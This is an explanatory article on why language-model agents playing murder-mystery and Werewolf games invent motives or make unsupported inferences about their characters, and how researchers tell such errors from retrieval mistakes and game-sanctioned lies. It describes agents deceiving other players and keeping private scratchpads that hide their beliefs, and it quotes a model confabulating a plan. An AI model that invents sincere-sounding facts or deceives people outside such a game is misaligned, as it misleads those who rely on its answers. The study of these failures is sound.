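# Invented motives and unsupported inference in language-model agents questioned about their hidden roles

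## What does a language-model agent know about the character it plays?

Researchers use murder mysteries and the party game Werewolf to test language models' reasoning, memory and deception. Every player in these games has a secret identity and talks to the others to protect it or to uncover theirs. In a typical experiment, several copies of a model each receive private information about a character and then question one another. They might ask "Where were you at eleven o'clock?", "How did you know the victim?" or "Why did you quarrel?"

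A reader who has the character's private text can trace many of the model's answers to it. In other answers, the model supplies a grudge, a debt or an alibi that nobody wrote for the character, in the same even tone. An invented motive is a reason for a character's act that neither appears in the character's private text nor follows from it. To recognise one, a reader needs to know what material the model had when it answered.

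### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each word is to come next in a text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defines it as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. Software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training on a vast body of human writing. Everything that shapes an answer is therefore in the text so far, called the context, or in the numerical weights fixed during training.

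Language models can role-play through text prediction alone. If the context begins with a description of a ship's engineer, followed by a question to that engineer, the most likely continuation is the kind of reply an engineer would give.

An agent is a model with additional software around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as systems that pursue goals using tools such as memory or a web browser, and calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". A game needs only a little scaffolding, in the form of a program that runs the model again at every turn with a role, a memory and a set of permitted actions. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes this cycle for Werewolf and for Avalon, another game of hidden loyalties. At each decision, the player receives a text containing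 its private observations, the public history and the rules. The model replies in ordinary language, and software converts the reply into a move such as a vote or an accusation. The model keeps nothing of the game between turns, so if the scaffolding leaves a fact out of the next prompt, the model doesn't have it for that turn.

### A murder mystery from script to vote

Jubensha (剧本杀, "scripted murder") is a Chinese detective role-playing game that grew out of Western murder mystery games and became very popular in the late 2010s. In *Deciphering Digital Detectives*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2023) collected 1,115 of these games, which average about 129,000 tokens each, and built ThinkThrice, a framework in which language-model agents play them without human help. They tested it on four games with four or five players each, using GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded, for the players. In one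 game, a passenger named Boss Yang dies on a cruise ship, the Sunshine, and the suspects are Mate Zhang, Boatman Wang, Dr. Ling and Secretary Wen.

A host with fixed questions runs the game. The host first gives each player a character script, a private text with the character's name, identity (murderer or civilian), life story and timeline for the day of the death. The players then introduce themselves, explain their relationship with the victim and account for their movements that day, and the others may question each speaker after the introduction. In the next two rounds, each player in turn picks someone to question. The host then deals clue cards with more information about the victim and the players, and three more rounds of questioning follow. At the end, everyone votes anonymously and the host announces the result. The civilians win if the murderer gets the most votes.

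Two of the study's nine rules are especially important for judging an answer: only the murderer may lie, and civilians must answer the host and the other players honestly, giving as much detail about the case as they know. A civilian who invents a past therefore breaks the rules, even if the other players like the story. The murderer may invent one, and is also the only player who knows everyone's identity for certain from the start, since all the others must be civilians.

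Other studies vary the format. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE*, use eight murder mysteries and divide each character's material into six parts:

- the character's background
- what the character sees, hears and does during the story
- relationships with the other characters
- personality and manner of speaking
- goals
- the rules the character must follow

Players must respond to any question they are asked. Clues in these games are extracts from the characters' own scripts, and any player can reveal one to everyone, so a private fact may become public during the game. The games also differ greatly in how much text they provide. The shortest has 3,039 words for five characters, or roughly 600 each, and the longest has 62,224 for seven, or almost 9,000 each. An agent in the shortest game will run out of written biography much sooner.

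Murder mystery games are designed with motives, so a player who asks why a character did something has good reason to expect that an answer exists. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games*, Zhong, Xie and colleagues (2026) train models on mysteries written by other models. Their system first outlines the day of the crime, including basic motives and secrets, and then writes the individual characters. Players must then work out the murderer's motive and method from clues and conversation.

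### The role card in Werewolf

Werewolf gives its players far less information. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) uses a common version with seven players: two werewolves, a seer, a guard and three villagers. At night the werewolves choose someone to attack, while the seer and the guard use their powers. By day all the players talk and vote to remove a suspect. The werewolves know each other's roles, while everyone else knows only their own.

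That private label is a role card. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) prints the complete prompts for its version of the game, and the werewolf's card contains only a count of the roles in play, the words "you are a werewolf" and the names of any teammates. It gives the werewolf no age, past or grievance against the village. When the werewolf has to speak, the agent is prompted for a role to pretend to have, a player to cast suspicion on, and a reason to suspect that player. The agent can build that reason from the day's conversation, but the card contains nothing that would explain why this werewolf took to killing, beyond the aim of winning.

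The games also differ in who is allowed to lie. Only one player may do so in Jubensha, whereas in Werewolf a false claim from anyone may be a legitimate move. According to *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), a werewolf, a seer and a villager may hear the same public dialogue but have different private evidence and incentives, and nothing guarantees that public statements are true.

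Some Werewolf agents get a little more than a role card, though still far less than a life story. In AIWolfDial, an international Werewolf competition for programs, the game server assigns each agent a name, age, gender and personality. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, found that this profile may leave out how the character talks. Their system therefore has the model write a short description of a speaking style, with sample utterances, at the start of the game and reuse it until the end. The model invents the style, but it does so because the designers asked for one, and the agent can consult the description afterwards.

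### What an agent can draw on

The prompts in ThinkThrice show what information an agent has when someone questions it about itself. For Boatman Wang, the prompt contains his character script, the rules, a background story that all players share, the current dialogue, a selection of earlier dialogue and a note on his relationship with the person asking. The prompt ends with the question of what Wang will say.

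The script is the main authority on Wang's past. The agent can add its observations, meaning the events it witnesses during play, such as a clue card on the table or, in Werewolf, the seer's result from the previous night. It also hears testimony from other players, which may be false. Testimony can concern the agent's own character, as when another passenger reports having seen Wang on deck. Some agents also have a private state, information that they carry from turn to turn without showing it to the others. *WOLF* (2025), a Werewolf test environment, gives each player a scratchpad for this purpose, so a werewolf can note privately that Emma is probably a villager while telling the table that Raj looks suspicious.

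A long game can produce more text than a model accepts at once, so the scaffolding stores earlier dialogue and other events outside the model and adds a few of them to the prompt when needed. ThinkThrice converts every observation into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. When a new event calls for a response, it converts that event too, finds the five most similar stored records, and adds them to the prompt. Tanaka and colleagues retrieve three records, and multiply each similarity score by a hand-set weight and by a factor that shrinks as the record ages.

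This kind of search ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question and cannot check whether they are true, so a murderer's false account of eleven o'clock can rank as high as an honest one. The search can also miss a passage the agent needs. Neither problem affects the character script in ThinkThrice, because agents have full access to their own script throughout the game. Even so, they answered only about 77 percent of questions about it correctly.

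The remaining source is general knowledge from training. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing agents, distinguishes knowledge in a model's parameters from knowledge in the context. The parameters hold a good deal about Socrates, but almost everything a model knows about a minor character in a cruise-ship mystery comes from the context. For Boatman Wang, training provides general knowledge of ships and smuggling and, as Shanahan and colleagues note, a large stock of character types and plots from novels and screenplays. This material helps the model sound like a boatman and can make a motive plausible, but it is not evidence that this boatman had that motive.

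### Kinds of question and kinds of answer

Some questions are about facts stated in a character's script. If asked when Dr. Ling met Mate Zhang, an agent with Dr. Ling's script only has to find the line that gives the time as 18:20.

A motive question is about why a character did something, such as why Boatman Wang joined Mate Zhang's drug purchases in Southeast Asia. In his script, Wang is reluctant at first, but the offer is "too tempting to refuse". The reason is stated, so the agent again has only to find it. Other motives are implied, and the agent must infer them from what the character wants and does. Some have no basis in the text. The question is worded the same way in every case, so the agent can't tell from the wording when the answer is missing.

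Answering an inference question requires combining several facts. An example is who made the thumping sound that Dr. Ling hears on her way to kill Boss Yang. In her script, she is preparing to go through the ventilation duct at 23:00, and in Secretary Wen's script, Wen leaves Yang's room through the same duct at that time. Wen most likely made the sound, but neither script alone is enough to show it, so an agent playing Dr. Ling has to learn of Wen's movements from conversation. If an agent draws a conclusion from real evidence that is too weak to support it, the inference is unsupported.

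A claim is grounded if it is supported by the agent's script, its observations or testimony it has heard. Wu and colleagues print a self-introduction in which the agent playing Wang makes both grounded and ungrounded claims. The agent explains that the offer was too tempting, which matches the script. It also calls Wang the most senior person on board, although the script makes an exception for the captain and Mate Zhang. The slip is trivial, but it shows that each sentence of a speech has to be checked separately.

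A claim can be grounded and still false, as when an agent accurately repeats the murderer's alibi. A lucky guess about the murder weapon would be true but ungrounded.

False output from a language model is usually called hallucination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to false statements in generated text, including citations, biographies and facts that do not exist. Answers to ordinary questions are judged against the real world, but Boatman Wang exists only in his game, so answers about him have to be judged against the script and the record of play.

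Some AI researchers use "confabulation", a term from psychology, as a synonym for "hallucination". *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) does this and distinguishes both from deception, which it defines as a misrepresentation that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. The definition deliberately leaves out intention, because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. Shanahan and colleagues take a firmer view. A person may say something false by honest mistake, by lying or out of a habit of making things up. In their view, only the habit applies directly to a dialogue agent, although the agent can play a character who is mistaken or who lies.

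For invented motives, it is more useful to define confabulation more narrowly, as a sincere-sounding account produced without access to the facts or causes it describes. An agent confabulates in this sense if it gives a detailed reason for a quarrel that no writer ever explained, but not if it copies a wrong time from a page in its prompt. "Sincere-sounding" describes only the wording, not what the model believes, if anything.

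## How does an invented motive differ from a retrieval error?

A retrieval error occurs when an agent gives a wrong answer, or none, even though its own material, such as the prompt, contains the fact. An invented motive is a reason the agent makes up for something its character did when the material gives no reason. The two can sound alike but need different fixes.

Boatman Wang's part in the drug trade is a convenient example because Wu and colleagues print a translated extract from his script. In the extract, Wang has worked on the Sunshine for over a decade and has a devoted son, Wang Xiaogong, who also works aboard. Most of his income comes from Mate Zhang, who takes him along to buy drugs, relies on him for protection and pays him a share of the profits. Wang was reluctant to join until a tempting offer won him over, and he came to regret joining but could not get out. A stranger later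 offers to help him take over the whole supply chain, and he refuses.

### Five answers to one question

Suppose another player asks Wang, "Why did you join?" The replies below are constructed examples, not model outputs, and their labels assume that the agent has only the printed extract.

| Constructed reply | Label | Comparison with the extract |
|---|---|---|
| "I didn't want to, but Zhang offered more money than I could turn down." | Grounded claim | This is the reason in the script. |
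| "Zhang needed someone to keep him safe on his buying trips." | Omission | True, but it leaves out why Wang agreed. |
| "I was eager from the start." | Contradiction | Wang was reluctant. |
| "My son was in debt, and I had to pay it off." | Invented motive | The extract contains no debt. |
| "My son works on this ship, so I did it to give him a better life." | Unsupported inference | The son is real, but nothing connects him to the decision. |

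Whether the debt reply counts as an invented motive depends on what the agent has read. In the complete game that Wu and colleagues print, Wang's daughter-in-law, Dr. Ling, tells him on the day of the murder that his son had died owing Boss Yang a large sum for drugs. She later admits to the other players that this was a lie. Wang was already in the drug trade by then, so the story cannot explain why he joined. Still, an agent that had read her story and gave the debt as his motive would have drawn a bad conclusion from testimony in the game, while an agent that had read only the extract would have made the debt up. An evaluator needs a record of the prompt as well as the reply to tell which happened.

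### Tracing the failure

The evaluator should first check whether the script contains a reason. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient context for a question if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the text. The evaluator can apply this test without knowing the correct answer. Wang's extract is sufficient for "Why did you join?" because it includes the sentence about the offer. Without that sentence, the details about the son, the ship and the drugs would be insufficient.

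If the script contains no motive, better search cannot supply one. It might well return the lines about Wang's son and his income, which the agent could use to invent a plausible motive. The people who run the game have to fix this, either by writing a motive into the script or by instructing the agent to admit that it has no answer. They could also look for such gaps before anyone plays. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, judge whether texts contained enough information to answer a question, and it matched human labels on 93 percent of 115 test items. Those items were factual questions, however, and motives may be harder to judge.

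If the script does contain the reason, the sentence may never have reached the model. This kind of retrieval error can happen when the scaffolding selects passages by similarity, since "Why did you join?" has few words in common with a sentence about a tempting offer. Better search fixes it, as does putting the whole script in the prompt. When Wu and colleagues gave their agents a searchable memory of the conversation, accuracy on questions about other characters rose from 30.5 to 40.2 percent, but it did not improve on questions about the agent's own script, which was already in the prompt. The questions covered facts of all kinds, not motives in particular.

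A model can also answer incorrectly when it has the right text. Researchers can isolate this failure by giving the model the passage that contains the answer, so it doesn't have to search. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 such failures in four small models. Most often, the models produced text with no meaningful overlap with the passage. This accounted for 61 percent of the largest model's failures and all of the smallest model's. The largest model declined to answer in another 24 percent of its failures. These models have at most 7 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about leading systems, but the method works for a model of any size.

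A misreading can sound just like an invented life story. Wu and colleagues quote an agent that was given Secretary Wen's script and asked how Mate Zhang helped Boss Yang enter the drug trade. The agent answered that Zhang knew the business because he had been addicted to drugs when he was young. In Wen's script, the former addict is Boss Yang. This is a retrieval error about another character's past, because the agent moved a real fact from one man to another.

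Comparing the answer with the passage can correct a misreading. ThinkThrice does this with two modules. To help with omissions, the first breaks the question into parts, looks for relevant facts in the script and adds any that the draft answer left out. To help with contradictions, the second splits the answer into separate claims, compares each with the script and asks for a new answer if too many fail. In the printed prompts, though, both modules work only on the timeline for the day of the murder, and the second module's prompt instructs the model to ignore everything else, so a false reason for joining the drug trade before the voyage would go unchecked.

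*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) makes similar distinctions for programs that search documents before answering. It separates search errors from errors in writing the answer, which include incomplete answers, misinterpretations and "abstention failure", where the model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined. The reply about protecting Zhang is incomplete, and the reply about being eager could come from a misinterpretation. The reply about the son's debts is an abstention failure if the script contains no reason. The full extract was in the prompt, so a correct answer was available, but the agent made one up.

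An agent may also read every sentence correctly and then draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. Joren and colleagues give the example that Bob's mother being born in New York doesn't mean Bob was born there. The reply about giving the son a better life contains the same kind of error. Wang has a son aboard and Wang joined the trade, but the extract doesn't connect these facts, or even establish that the son was working on the ship at the time. Retrieving more passages about the son would not necessarily help. The agent, or a program checking its work, has to list the facts behind the conclusion and determine whether they are enough to support it.

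Finally, the speaker may be lying on purpose. As a civilian, Wang has to tell the truth, but a murderer who blamed a son's debts might be playing well, and there would be nothing to fix. The wording is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, designers need a record of what the character is supposed to hide. Rahmati and Zhao (2026), in *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games*, keep such a record for their interrogation game by marking each item the suspect may reveal as true or false in the story. *CHARM* (2026) studies a different fault, in which the model uses facts that it knows but the character could not.

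### Contradiction and addition

Summarization researchers had already distinguished output that contradicts a source from output that adds to it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) uses "intrinsic hallucination" for text that misrepresents source material and "extrinsic hallucination" for text that ignores the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines the terms slightly differently. Under its definitions, intrinsic output contradicts the source, while the source can neither support nor contradict extrinsic output. If an article says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is extrinsic if the article never mentions them.

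"I was eager from the start" is an intrinsic hallucination by either definition, and the claim about the son's debts is extrinsic. The omission is neither, because everything the reply does say is true to the script. The reply about the son's better life is intrinsic by the 2020 definition, because it misuses a real detail from the script, but extrinsic by the 2022 definition, because nothing in the script rules it out.

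Later papers changed the definitions again. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data and uses "intrinsic" for any output that is inconsistent with the input, including output that the input merely fails to support. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) likewise calls output intrinsic if it "contradicts or oversteps" the input. Under these definitions, the son's debts would most naturally count as intrinsic, though they were extrinsic in the 2022 survey. For questions about a character, "contradiction" and "addition" are clearer terms than "intrinsic" and "extrinsic".

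The 2022 survey notes that an addition may be correct, since a summary can include a true fact that the article left out. Claims about made-up characters can't be checked against outside facts, so *FURINA* (2025), a role-playing benchmark, judges established characters against what models learned in training and made-up ones against the context the models receive. In Jubensha, the nearest equivalent to outside facts is the host's manual, which contains a full account of the case. If the manual gave the son's debts as Wang's reason but Wang's script did not, the reply would be true in the game but still ungrounded.

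### Why motives are harder to classify than times

A reader can check a time against a single line of the script. In the extract, Dr. Ling knocks on Wang's door at 19:30, but in the printed game, the agent playing Wang says that Dr. Ling came at around 6 PM.

Motives seldom exclude each other in this way. Wang could have joined both for the money and for his son, so the stated reason does not rule out a second one. The extract also gives no reason for wanting the money, so "to pay my son's debts" could explain why "the offer was too tempting". An invented motive will therefore usually add to the source without contradicting it, and a check for contradictions alone will miss it.

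Sometimes the script gives more than one reason for a character's action. Secretary Wen boards the Sunshine for her own protection, because Boss Yang has begun to suspect her. A few lines later, her script describes the voyage as her last chance to kill him. An evaluator whose answer key contained only "self-protection" would mark "to get rid of Yang" as wrong, although the script supports it equally well.

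A motive can also fit everything known about a character without any evidence that the character had it. In the printed game, Wen asks Wang why he used the junior worker (his own son) to stir up trouble between Boatman Wang and Mate Zhang so that Boatman Wang would side with him. The question is garbled, because Wang is Boatman Wang. The agent playing Wang apologises and explains that he hoped to set Boss Yang and Mate Zhang against each other to protect Dr. Ling. Neither the extract nor his earlier account of the day contains such a plan. Wang later asks Wen much the same question, and the agent playing Wen also supplies a reason, with one sentence almost identical to Wang's. Wang's answer is plausible, since protecting Dr. Ling is quite in character for him and he did speak to Yang on her behalf that day, but this isn't evidence that he had the plan. This is a single exchange between agents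 running on GPT-3.5, so it doesn't show how often such answers occur.

Tests that plant errors in a character's biography can't cover a motive that nobody wrote, because they work by altering true statements. In *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024) took 495 true statements about nine well-known real or literary characters, made two false versions of each and turned these into questions. They then checked whether a model playing the character would object. They sorted the statements into memories of events (300 of the 495), relationships, attitudes and identity, with no separate category for motives.

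### A test of support

The labels in the table depend on whether a careful reader of the script alone would accept the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this test. A statement s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

The evaluator first rewrites the reply so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "It was for him" becomes "Boatman Wang joined Mate Zhang's drug trade for the sake of his son". The evaluator then adds "According to Wang's script" to the front and judges whether the resulting sentence is acceptable. It is acceptable if it gives the tempting offer as the motive, but not if it gives the son. For claims about events during play, the source, P, would also include clue cards and testimony. Annotators who applied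 the method to conversational answers, summaries and descriptions of tables reached moderate to high agreement, but none of these tasks was about the motives of fictional characters.

Whether an invented motive counts as supported depends on how much support the evaluator requires. Under the fact-checking prompt in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), a document can support a statement without making it explicitly, as long as it strongly implies it. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) uses a weaker definition, in which evidence supports a claim if it gives a reader more reason to believe it, all else equal. A man with a son has slightly more reason to want money for his family than a man without one, so "I did it for my son" arguably passes the weaker test. Many other invented motives would pass too, because a plausible motive is one that suits the character, so strong implication is the better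 standard here.

Some replies are hard to judge even by that standard. "I joined because my wages were poor" is not in the extract, but Wang's salary there is "meager", most of his income comes from the drug trade, and the offer was too good to refuse. Most careful readers would probably accept the reply. They would also accept "I knew it was against the law", although they would have to rely on their own knowledge of the law. Rashkin and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a text gives the running times of three films and a reader has to know that they make up *The Lord of the Rings* before adding them up. Such background knowledge does no harm if practically every reader shares it, which would not be true of a claim like "ship's engineers always have gambling debts".

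If the script supports several motives, the evaluator can accept any of them. Wen may say that she boarded to protect herself or to kill Yang, but not that either was her only reason.

A hedged reply such as "Perhaps I was thinking of my son" is hard to reject because the script doesn't rule it out, so an agent could pass the test every time by adding "perhaps". The other players will probably still hear a motive, so the evaluator should remove the hedge and test the remaining claim.

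## When is an invented answer an error, and when is it a lie or fair improvisation?

An answer can fail the "According to Wang's script" test and still be a good move. The murderer in a Jubensha game has good reason to contradict the script, and an agent playing Boatman Wang probably does no harm by adding that his mother taught him to cook. An evaluator who marked every unsupported statement as an error would penalise agents for playing well. A true answer can also be a bad move. A guilty suspect who confessed when asked "What's your name?" would be telling the truth but would spoil the game.

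Two kinds of unsupported answer are legitimate. A strategic lie is a false statement that the role permits and that serves the player's aim in the game. Permitted improvisation is an added detail that contradicts nothing and does not affect the puzzle. The limits depend on the rules, which differ even among games written for human players.

### What human players may make up

Shot In The Dark Mysteries' *Welcome to Your Murder Mystery Package*, a guide for party hosts, leaves almost no room for invention. Suspects must volunteer some of their information, such as alibis. They may keep the rest to themselves, but must answer truthfully if someone asks about it directly. If a question goes beyond their material, they reply, "I have nothing to say about that," so the questioner knows to try something else. Even the player cast as the murderer can be honest, because their material doesn't reveal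 who did it.

Freeform Games, another publisher, lets characters lie. It notes that some games forbid players to lie about their backgrounds, because players need all the clues to solve the murder, but that some people lie anyway. Its own games keep the murder solvable by printing the important clues and secrets. A player with the right ability card can make another player show a printed secret. Someone who plays the murderer may deny the murder in character, but may not deny having a secret to show, because then the player would be lying.

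Freeform Games' *Playing a Murder Mystery Game* (2019) warns players that their booklet describes what their character believes, which may not be true, so a player who answers honestly from it can still say something false.

The same publisher, Freeform Games, encourages hosts to improvise. When a guest wants to do something outside the rules, *The golden rules for hosting a murder mystery game* advises the host to consider whether it would spoil the game for anyone else and, if in doubt, to make something up. A host who knows the whole plot can judge this, but an agent with only one character's script often can't, because a detail that seems harmless in Wang's script may conflict with Dr. Ling's.

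At the far extreme, Agoston Torok's *Murder Mystery Ultimate* (2023) has no script. Players invent the story as they go, and most of what they say about one another becomes true because they said it. They earn points by catching inconsistencies, so a contradiction is still an error even when everything is invented.

### Adrian Gale's alibis

Rahmati and Zhao studied invention in *The Interrogation of Adrian Gale*, a game in which the player is a detective who questions Gale, the main suspect in a missing-person case, by typing whatever they like. People wrote the whole story in advance, and a language model supplies only Gale's side of the conversation. Gale is supposed to resist questioning and lie, so counting his false statements would not measure how often the model failed.

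They therefore define hallucination as a breach of the authored story. A reply counts if its syntax is faulty, or if it makes a claim that nobody wrote and that does at least one of the following:

- breaks the logic of the story
- contradicts the source material
- introduces a clue that the player cannot investigate with the evidence in the game

They exclude two kinds of reply. Harmless background, such as hobbies, childhood memories or general work routines, counts as successful role-play, because no prompt can cover a whole life. A true fact that comes out too early or too abruptly counts as a pacing failure.

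In one session, the detective asked where Gale was at the time of the incident. Gale said he had been running errands and had stopped around midnight at "a 24-hour depot on the outskirts of town". A sensible detective would want to speak to the staff there, but the story contains no depot, so there is nothing for the detective to find.

In another session, a lie worked as intended. Gale had said a scream was the noise of old plumbing he was repairing that night. When the detective pressed him about the time, he said he had been working a night shift. Both claims were in the authored material, and the game listed them as incompatible. The player linked them on the screen and broke the alibi.

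The plumbing story and the depot story sound equally plausible, but detective work could expose only the plumbing story, because the writers had planned a way to expose it.

The study has no category for motives, but by its definition of an error, an invented motive would be one if it sent the player looking for evidence that didn't exist, such as a debt to a moneylender who is not in the game. A remark that Gale took up his trade because his father did would pass as background. An invented motive for the crime itself would rarely be so harmless, since the motive is usually part of what the detective is trying to work out.

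### Giving the suspect a lie to tell

To keep Gale's lies within the story, Rahmati and Zhao built a structured knowledge tree. Each node holds one claim, and records whether the claim is true, whether the player knows it yet, which claims it contradicts and which further claims it unlocks. The system then uses the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, in three separate calls:

1. The analysis call compares the player's question with the claims that are currently available but still hidden. It picks the most relevant one, or none if nothing fits.
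2. The dialogue call writes Gale's reply and works the chosen fact or lie into it.
3. The detection call checks whether the reply clearly conveyed that claim. If it did, the game marks the claim as revealed and unlocks the ones below it.

The writers have already supplied an alibi, so the model no longer has to invent one. But the detection call checks only that the planned claim is present, so it would not remove an unplanned mention of a depot from an otherwise correct reply.

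For comparison, a second version of the game used one model with one long prompt that described the character and the story. Thirty-three people played both versions for 20 minutes each, in random order. The share of replies with at least one critical hallucination was 17.80 percent with the single prompt and 6.27 percent with the tree, a relative reduction of about 65 percent. The counts below follow from the percentages Rahmati and Zhao report for each type.

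| Type of error | Single prompt | Knowledge tree |
|---|---|---|
| False alibi that nobody wrote | 88 (57.9%) | 13 (26.5%) |
| Invented person, place or lead | 42 (27.6%) | 27 (55.1%) |
| Contradiction of the physical setting | 15 (9.9%) | 2 (4.1%) |
| Broken syntax or stepping out of character | 5 (3.3%) | 0 |
| Acceptance of evidence that the player made up | 2 (1.3%) | 7 (14.3%) |
| Total | 152 | 49 |

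False alibis account for 75 of the 103 errors that disappeared, as expected if the tree mainly supplies alibis. Invented people and places fell much less and became the most common error. Gale accepted the player's made-up evidence slightly more often with the tree, but seven cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. The error types also overlap. Rahmati and Zhao use the depot to illustrate both false alibis and invented places, so the totals are more reliable than each type's share.

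The comparison has other weaknesses. Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024, so its error rate is a poor guide to current models. The two versions had different stories, with a different motive for Gale, so one may have left more gaps to fill. Only the tree version showed players a board of discovered and undiscovered clues. Rahmati and Zhao suggest that the board led players to ask more focused questions and try fewer tricks, which would have reduced errors regardless of what the model was doing. They tested the system as a whole, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They also give no figure for how well independent raters agreed on what counted as a hallucination.

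### What the players noticed

The players barely noticed the difference between the two versions of Gale, although one made critical errors nearly three times as often as the other. They answered nine survey questions about each version on a five-point scale, and none showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. They rated Gale's memory and the consistency of his personality about the same in both versions.

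The players had never read the underlying story, so the depot was as believable to them as any real clue. Rahmati and Zhao expected this and counted errors from the game logs rather than from player ratings. Such ratings can show that a suspect is convincing, but they are not evidence that its answers are grounded.

Players complained that the Gale with the tree volunteered information for no apparent reason. The dialogue call has to fit the chosen claim into the current reply, even if the question only touched on it. If the claim is about tunnels, Gale may talk as though the detective had mentioned them first. The tree prevents many invented alibis, but it can cause the model to invent part of the conversation.

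The single-prompt version also revealed true information it was supposed to hide. Ten of the 33 players got a full confession from it, after an average of 33.6 turns, and one of them did so by bluffing about a GPS tracker. No player got a confession from the tree version, in large part because the game puts the confession after the fourth of five phases and no player found more than three contradictions in the time allowed.

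### A scoring rule for murderers

Wu and colleagues also had to decide how to score lies when they evaluated their Jubensha agents. An annotator read 100 self-introductions alongside the character scripts and scored each from 1 to 5 for authenticity, meaning how true it was to the script. Departures from the script lowered the score, unless a murderer made one that did not involve other players, so that nobody else could judge whether it was true. The annotator treated those departures as strategic lying and took off no points.

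The rule is easy to test with constructed examples. Suppose that the murderer killed Boss Yang at eleven o'clock.

| The murderer's statement | What it is | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "I was asleep in my cabin at eleven." | A lie | Excused |
| "I'm 52", when the script gives 42 and age has no bearing on the case | A mistake | Excused |
| "I was with Dr. Ling at eleven." | A risky lie | Penalised |
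| "I saw Dr. Ling leave Yang's room." | A false accusation | Penalised |

The rule gives the right result for the right reason only for the alibi about sleeping. It excuses the wrong age because nobody else can check it, even though giving a wrong age doesn't help the murderer. It penalises the false accusation even though the game expressly allows the murderer to frame others, which can't be done without involving them.

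A speech from the study shows another difficulty in applying the rule. The agent playing Secretary Wen says that she was always by Boss Yang's side on the day he died, but according to her script, she went to see Dr. Ling at 18:10 and took poison from the medical room at 18:30. Wen is a civilian, so the statement is an error. If a murderer had made the same claim, the annotator would have had trouble classifying it. The claim mentions only the dead man, which is a reason to excuse it, but Dr. Ling could refute it, which is a reason not to. It would also be an odd lie for a murderer, since it puts her next to the victim.

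The rule therefore picks out false statements that a murderer can make safely, which are not the same as lies. Rahmati and Zhao would judge many of them the opposite way. Wu and colleagues would excuse the depot alibi in a murderer because it involves nobody else, but Rahmati and Zhao count it as an error because nobody can check it. Each judgement suits its own game, since a Jubensha murderer is competing against the other players and is entitled to a lie they can't expose, whereas Adrian Gale is meant to be caught.

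The same annotator also scored how much of the script each speech covered, and here the exception for murderers was better. The annotator ignored a missing fact if revealing it could have drawn suspicion onto the speaker. The rule for false statements would improve if it similarly excused only those that hide something incriminating or push suspicion onto someone else. The false alibis and the accusation would then all count as lies, and the wrong age would count as an error.

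Even then, an agent playing the murderer might misread the script and give a false answer that happens to help it. Comparing the answer with the lies in a knowledge tree would reveal the mistake, as would the agent's private note about its plans, if the note reflects what actually produced the answer.

### Vaudeville

*Vaudeville*, a commercial detective game from Bumblebee Studios, shows how this confusion feels to a player. It went on sale in June 2023 in an unfinished "early access" version. Players question nine suspects about three murders by typing or speaking. According to Epic Games Store's *What is Vaudeville?*, Meta's Llama 3 generates the characters' replies based on a script from the studio. The reviews described here predate Llama 3's release in 2024, so the reviewers played with an earlier model.

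In the forum thread *Vaudeville, a game made (almost) entirely with AI*, the developer, Simone of Bumblebee Studios, explained in 2023 that the characters needed meticulous scripting. Without it, they would make up stories that were unrelated to the plot or contradicted it, or would give away the solution when asked. A forum member who tried the demo was impressed and thought the characters did a good job of skirting questions they couldn't answer.

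The reviewer for MKAU Gaming found it hard to tell whether a suspect was being deceptive or the AI was malfunctioning, because there were no visible or audible signs of lying. Characters forgot conversations from a few minutes earlier, and their accounts changed in ways that didn't seem like deliberate omissions. Some details that came up in conversations with several suspects led nowhere after a lot of questioning.

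Majarucon (2024), in *Vaudeville Review*, gave the game 40 out of 100 as a mystery but enjoyed it as a toy. Majarucon spent two hours convincing the characters that one of them, Monsieur Saxabar, had committed the murder because he "hated anime". The player invented this motive, and the characters went along with it. The official solution stayed the same, so their new testimony was useless to anyone trying to solve the case.

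These are individual impressions, and neither reviewer had the characters' scripts to check answers against, so some of the inconsistencies may have been intentional. But a player can't tell which, and Rahmati and Zhao make the same criticism of the game after observing playthroughs. A lie is useful evidence in a detective story because someone had a reason to tell it. If any contradiction might be a malfunction, the player can't safely conclude anything from one.

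### How much invention a game can absorb

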